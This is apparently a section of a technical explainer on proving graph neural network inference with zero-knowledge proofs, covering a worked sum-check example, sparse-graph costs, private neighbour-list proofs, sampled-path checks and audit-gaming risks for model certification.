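*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin et al., 2026) defines the two properties a cryptographic commitment needs. It must be hiding, so that it leaks nothing about the data, and binding, so that nobody can feasibly open it to different data later.

For a query about node 1 of the toy graph, the provider would publish one commitment to W and another to the graph and features. It would then prove that it knows data matching both commitments and that the GNN computes class 1 for node 1 from that data. A zero-knowledge proof reveals nothing except that these claims are true.

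### The sum-check protocol on a graph layer

Most proof systems for neural networks rely on the sum-check protocol, according to Li, Liang and Dong, in *Sparsity-Aware Protocol for ZK-friendly ML Models*. It lets a verifier check a very long sum without adding it up. One output value of a graph layer, for node i and output feature j, is such a sum:

```
Y[i,j] = sum over all nodes k and features l of  S[i,k] · H[k,l] · W[l,j]
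```

In the first layer on Cora, k runs over 2,708 nodes and l over 1,433 features, which gives about 3.9 million terms. The protocol writes k in 12 bits and l in 11, enough for 4,096 nodes and 2,048 features, and fills the unused positions with zeros.

Each matrix then needs values at positions other than 0 and 1. If a table holds a at position 0 and b at position 1, the straight line a(1 − t) + bt extends it to every other t. For example, the first column of the toy W is [1,3], so its value at t = 2 is 5. The same formula extends longer tables, one bit of the position at a time.

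Suppose the provider claims that node 2 of the toy layer scores 9 for class 1. Nodes 1, 2 and 3 get the binary numbers 00, 01 and 10, and contribute 1, 3 and 5 to the score. In each round, the prover leaves one bit free, adds up everything else and sends the result as a polynomial in t. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1 add up to the current claim, then draws a random t. The polynomial's value there is the next claim:

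```
bit left free       prover sends         verifier checks     random t   next claim
first node bit      4 - 2t + 3t²         4 + 5 = 9              2           12
second node bit     9 - 30t + 24t²       9 + 3 = 12             3          135
feature bit         30 + 65t + 10t²      30 + 105 = 135         2          200

final check         S · H · W at the random point = (-5) · (-8) · 5 = 200
```

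In the first round, nodes 1 and 2, whose first bit is 0, contribute 4, and node 3 contributes 5. After three rounds, the verifier needs only one value from each extended matrix. A real system does all this arithmetic modulo a large prime p, which is unnecessary here because the numbers are small.

Now suppose the provider claims a score of 7, which would move node 2 to class 2. The provider can't send the true first polynomial, because its values at t = 0 and t = 1 add up to 9. It could send 4 − 4t + 3t² instead, whose values add up to 4 + 3 = 7. But at t = 2 this polynomial equals 8, while the true value is 12, so the provider has to defend another false claim in the next round.

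The provider escapes only if the verifier happens to draw a t at which the false and true polynomials agree. Both have degree at most 2, because only two of the three matrices depend on any one bit: S and H on a node bit, H and W on a feature bit. Two different polynomials of degree 2 agree at no more than two points, so the chance is at most 2/p per round. Cora's first layer takes 12 + 11 = 23 rounds, and a false value passes with probability at most

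```
23 · 2/p = 46/p
```

The prover sends three numbers per round, 69 in total. To check the whole output matrix at once, the verifier starts from a random point in the extended matrix, which serves the same purpose as the random vector in Freivalds' check. With 16 output features, this adds 12 + 4 = 16 random numbers and raises the bound to 62/p.

Chen, Tang and Kang (2025) report in *ZKTorch* that the widely used Halo2 system works with 256-bit numbers, which would make the bound 46/p about 4 × 10⁻⁷⁶. Other systems use 64 or 32 bits. With 32 bits, the bound rises to about 1 in 93 million. This may be enough if a live verifier draws each t, but most systems let the prover derive t by hashing its earlier messages, so that anyone can check the finished proof later. A dishonest prover can then retry in private until it finds a t that lets a false claim pass, so a system with 32-bit arithmetic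 has to take its random values from a larger set.

A verifier who holds S, H and W can do the final check directly. For a customer who doesn't hold them, the prover uses a polynomial commitment, which lets it reveal the value of a committed matrix at one point and prove that the value is right. ZKTorch uses a common scheme called KZG, which a group of parties has to set up once with a secret number. Anyone who learned that number could forge proofs, but nobody can recover it as long as at least one member of the group was honest.

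In a second layer, H is the output of the first layer, so the final claim about H becomes the starting claim for another round of proofs. This continues back to the input features.

### Making the cost depend on edges

After padding, Cora's S is a table of 4,096 by 4,096 entries, or about 16.8 million, of which only 13,566 are nonzero. For the social network with 194 million users, the padded table would have 7 × 10¹⁶ entries, of which about 56 billion would be nonzero. A prover that processed the full table could handle Cora but not the social network.

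Processing the node bits first, as in the example, avoids some of this work because the prover then needs only a list of node contributions and a row of S, with 4,096 entries each. For the feature bits, it needs lists of 2,048 entries. With this order, the 23 rounds take about 37,000 additions and as many multiplications, by Li and colleagues' operation count. Preparing the lists takes one pass over the nonzero entries.

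The prover also has to avoid committing to the full table for S. It can instead commit to a list of edges and calculate the value of S at the random point as a sum with one term per nonzero entry, but it must also prove that it calculated the sum correctly. Li and colleagues credit the earlier systems Spartan and Lasso with commitments for sparse data of this kind.

SpaGKR, a proof system designed for pruned networks, makes the prover's work on a linear layer grow with the number of nonzero weights instead of the size of the weight matrix. Adding up neighbours' features in a graph neural network is also multiplication by a sparse matrix, so the method should carry over. The prover does even less work when every weight is −1, 0 or 1, because additions and subtractions replace the multiplications. A GCN's adjacency matrix can meet this condition even with degree scaling. The scaling factor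 for an edge is the product of one number for each of its two nodes, so a program can scale the features, multiply by a matrix of 0s and 1s to add up neighbours, and scale the result.

Li and colleagues estimate a 45-fold gain for networks with sparse weights over methods that ignore sparsity. They calculated this figure rather than measuring it, and the gain for a graph layer would depend on how sparse the graph is.

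*TeleSparse* (Maheri, Haddadi and Davidson, 2025) prunes a trained network so that proving its computation takes fewer resources. An owner who does this has to treat the pruned network as the specified one.

### Proving a neighbour list without revealing it

If the graph were public, a proof system could build its edges into the circuit, the fixed list of equations that the proof has to satisfy. With a private graph, the provider must instead supply the edges as committed data and prove that it used all of a node's neighbours and no others, without revealing which rows of the edge list it read.

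ZKGraph does this for database queries. Wu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Verifiable Graph Query Evaluation via Expansion-Centric Operator Decomposition*, have the prover go through every row of the edge list and mark the rows that start at the queried node. For node 2 of the toy graph:

```
edge list     (1,2)  (2,1)  (2,3)  (3,2)
mark            0      1      1      0
```

The circuit forces a row's mark to be 1 exactly when its first number is 2, so the provider can't skip an edge. It then checks that the marked rows match the claimed neighbours, in any order. To do this, it uses two random numbers α and β to turn each pair (s,t) into s + αt + β, multiplies the results for each list, and compares the two products. With α = 10 and β = 7, the correct pairs (2,1) and (2,3) give 19 · 39 = 741. If the provider listed node 1 twice and left out node 3, the product would be 19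 · 19 = 361.

Checking every row may look wasteful for a node with two neighbours. Ordinary GNN software uses a compressed format (CSR) that records where each node's neighbours begin, so it can jump straight to them. But a circuit has a fixed layout, and proving that a jump went to the right place takes extra checks. In the ZKGraph tests, the plain edge list was much faster:

| Storage format | Proving time | Verification time | Proof size |
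|---|---|---|---|
| Edge list | 11.42 s | 4.26 ms | 1.47 KB |
| CSR | 40.36 s | 10.83 ms | 6.22 KB |

A two-layer GNN also needs the neighbours of each neighbour. ZKGraph can prove the neighbour lists of a set of nodes in one pass over the edges. The proof took 50 seconds and 2.46 GB of memory whether the set had 10 nodes or 200. Proving each list separately took 21 seconds for 10 nodes and 383 seconds for 200.

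A GCN usually treats connections such as friendships and citations as running in both directions, and a provider could drop one direction. ZKGraph can store each pair of nodes once, with the smaller node number first. To prove that it reordered a pair correctly, the prover shows that the sum and product of the two numbers have not changed. For example, (5,2) and (2,5) both have a sum of 7 and a product of 10. Storing each pair once reduced the time for a set of nodes from 21.67 seconds, when both directions were stored, to 8.22 seconds.

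The tests used social-network databases with 60,000 to 180,000 rows in the main table, and proving time grew in proportion to the number of rows. Storing Cora's citations in both directions would take only 10,858 rows. At 50 seconds per 60,000 rows, proving a single pass for the large social network would take about a year and a half. The verifier's work hardly changes with database size.

ZKGraph returns neighbours but does not run a GNN. To be part of one, it would have to keep the neighbour list secret and pass it to a second proof that adds up the features.

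### Activation functions, attention and sampling

Sum-check handles additions and multiplications, but a GNN also has other steps, such as activation functions. An early system, *SafetyNets* (2017), accepted only networks that can be written as arithmetic circuits. Newer systems often prove an activation function with a lookup table. For ReLU, the table lists every allowed input beside its output, such as (−3, 0) and (5, 5), and the prover shows that each pair it used is in the table. A hidden layer with 16 features per node needs 43,328 lookups for all of Cora. Chen and colleagues use a lookup method whose proving time does not depend on the size of the table.

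Proving a maximum over neighbours requires showing that the result is at least as large as every neighbour's value and that it equals one of them. This takes a comparison for each edge and feature, whereas a sum needs only additions.

Attention is harder because the proof also has to cover how a GAT calculates the entries of S. Every edge needs an exponential, which the prover can look up in a table, and every node needs a division by the total over its neighbours. The prover can prove the division by showing that the quotient times the total gives the original number. ZKTorch supports these operations, which transformers also use, but a transformer's attention has a regular shape. In a graph, one node may have two neighbours and another ten thousand, so a fixed circuit has to work edge by edge or pad the shorter neighbour lists with dummy entries.

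Proof systems also need whole numbers, so they scale and round the weights and features, as Slalom does. With a scale factor of 256, the product of two scaled numbers has a scale of 256², so the prover has to divide by 256 and prove that it rounded correctly. To prove that 1,000 divided by 256 rounds down to 3, it shows that 1,000 = 3 · 256 + 232 and that the remainder is between 0 and 255.

The documentation for zkonduit's *EZKL*, an open-source tool for proving neural network computations, warns that the tool's outputs may differ slightly from those of the original Python program. For example, a node that scores 4.9 for class 1 and 4.8 for class 2 belongs to class 1, but rounding both scores to 5 produces a tie. The specification therefore has to name the whole-number version of the GNN. The verifier then needs no tolerance for small differences, so a dishonest provider cannot use one to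 hide small changes.

As with attestation, the customer can supply the seed for neighbour sampling. Both sides could expand it into a public list of random numbers outside the proof. Inside the proof, the provider would use each number to pick a position in a node's neighbour list. Sampling 25 neighbours and then 10 neighbours of each takes 275 draws. The provider could still bias the sample by removing or rearranging neighbours before drawing, so the neighbour lists must be complete and in a fixed order.

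### General proof systems and their costs

As of December 2026, no published proof system appears to have been designed for GNNs and tested on one. General tools could probably handle small GNNs. EZKL accepts any computation exported in ONNX, a common format for neural networks. ZKTorch also starts from ONNX and supports 61 types of layer used in convolutional, recurrent and transformer networks. It splits a network into basic operations, proves each one and merges the proofs. In tests on networks other than GNNs, Chen and colleagues report that ZKTorch generated proofs up to six times faster than a general-purpose framework, and that its proofs were at least three times smaller than those of specialised protocols.

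*Scalable zkSNARKs for Matrix Computations* (Cong, Chow and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework that might suit a GCN, since it treats a network as a series of matrix operations and hides which operations the network uses. For M operations on matrices with n rows and columns, the proving time grows with M · n², while proof size and verification time grow only with the logarithm of M · n. The n² factor is a problem for S because, on the large social network, n² would be about 670,000 times the number of nonzero entries in S.

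Published measurements mostly concern language models, for which proving times have fallen quickly. Li and colleagues cite a system that needed 90 hours to prove a single-word answer from a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and a later one that took 1 to 15 minutes for models of up to 13 billion. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* covers a commercial system, Attestable, that proved answers from Gemma 4 31B on a single H100 GPU. Its proofs were 4.35 to 7.92 MiB, and checking them on a processor took 157 to 648 milliseconds. The company reported 53 tokens per second on a sequence of 16,000 tokens but no total proving time. It also did not name its proof system or publish a soundness analysis, so outsiders cannot check its security claims.

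A small GNN needs far less computation than these models. The first layer of a GCN on Cora takes about 62 million multiplications, even counting multiplications by zero, which is less than a hundredth of what a 13-billion-parameter model does for one token. Existing methods should therefore be practical for proving a small GNN's computation. For a large social network, the edges are the main obstacle.

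A provider can also spread the work of proving over many queries. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes proofs for the language model DeepSeek-V3 and reuses the proof for a weight matrix in later multiplications. A transductive GNN with a fixed graph and no sampling allows much more reuse, because its answers don't change until the next update. The provider could prove the answers for all nodes once, commit to them in a Merkle tree and then open one entry per query. For Cora, an opening would need 12 hashes, or 384 bytes. Each daily rebuild of the graph would require one new proof, regardless of the number of queries.

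### Opening random parts of the computation

Anchuri and colleagues propose a much faster check that does not prove every step. The provider records every intermediate value of the run (the execution trace) and commits to it in a Merkle tree. The verifier then picks a random output and asks for all the values and weights that feed into it. After checking that they produce the claimed output, the verifier picks one of these values at random and repeats the check one layer back, until it reaches the input.

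An initial approach checked isolated values, but two different models often differed visibly only in the later layers, so a check in an early layer usually failed to tell them apart. Following a path back to the input avoids this problem. Proving takes milliseconds instead of minutes, although the proofs are somewhat larger than conventional ones.

In tests on the image network ResNet-18 and the language model Llama-2-7B, the check distinguished the committed model from a substitute whenever the two behaved very differently. Three attempts to forge a trace also failed, including one that swapped the most and least likely words in the true output and adjusted the intermediate values to fit.

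Checking random paths can miss a forgery that changes very little. If a provider alters a single value in a layer of N values, a random path finds it with probability 1/N. In a two-layer GCN on Cora with 16 hidden features, an average node has about 5 entries in its row of S, counting itself, so about 80 hidden values feed into each output. One path would catch a single altered value about 1 time in 80, and the verifier would need about 240 paths for a 95 percent chance of catching it. Opening all 80 values would take less work and would be certain to catch it. Random paths therefore make more sense for wide or deep networks than for a small GNN.

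The method also reveals the opened weights and intermediate values to the verifier. It assumes that the network's wiring is public. In a GNN, the wiring between layers includes the graph's edges, so the provider would have to publish them or reveal the neighbours of every node on the path. Anchuri and colleagues suggest that zero-knowledge proofs could hide the opened values with some extra overhead.

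A second protocol is for a customer who can query two servers, at least one of which is honest. If their answers differ, the servers narrow the disagreement to a single step, which the customer checks. For a GNN, both servers would need to add up neighbours' values in the same order, or rounding could make two honest servers disagree.

### Valid proofs about the wrong data

A proof shows that an answer follows from the committed data, but not that the data are correct. If the provider deletes an edge before committing to the graph, as in the attestation example, it can still give a valid proof of the wrong class. The customer needs separate evidence that the commitment is to the right graph, such as a signature from an auditor who has seen the graph. All customers should also receive the same commitment, or the provider could show the auditor one graph and use another for everyone else.

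Luck and colleagues studied a less obvious gap, in which the provider never switches models. An auditor wants to certify that a secret model is accurate. The provider commits to the model and proves in zero knowledge that the model does well on the auditor's test data. Later, the provider proves that each answer to a customer came from the committed model.

The gap arises if the provider sees the test data before committing. It can then construct training data so that an honestly trained model passes the audit but fails elsewhere. For instance, it might label the test examples correctly and most others wrongly. In one experiment, a model passed the audit with over 99 percent accuracy but scored below 30 percent on fresh examples from the same source. Statistical tests comparing the training and audit data did not reveal the manipulation. A proof of training would not reveal it either, because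 the provider follows the training procedure exactly.

Luck and colleagues examined nine certification schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. Three of those six were not described in enough detail for a firm verdict, but they were meant to use public audit data, which would make the attack possible. Luck and colleagues stress that the cryptography is not broken. To prevent the attack, they propose testing the model on data independent of both the model and its training set, for example by drawing the data after the provider has committed.

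In the transductive setting, the provider already holds every node it will be asked about, but the auditor can still keep some of the labels secret until the provider has committed to the model. Once an audit has revealed those labels, they can't be used to test the next version. On a public benchmark such as Cora, the labels are public from the start, so the auditor can't keep them secret.

### Private inference without proof of correctness

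Some systems use similar cryptography to keep inference private rather than to verify it. CryptGNN, the secret-sharing system by Sen and colleagues described earlier, hides both the model owner's weights and the customer's graph. But it relies on every server to follow the protocol, so it does not guarantee a correct answer.

In the earlier secret-sharing example, the last two digits of 34 + 69 gave the correct neighbourhood sum of 3. If the second server returns 70 instead of 69, the result is 4. The server can change the sum without knowing the true features. The customer could detect the change only if the servers added authentication codes to their shares or proved that they had processed them correctly.

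A zero-knowledge proof, by contrast, hides the provider's weights and graph from the customer, but the provider still sees the query. A customer who wants a private query and a verified answer needs a protocol that provides both.
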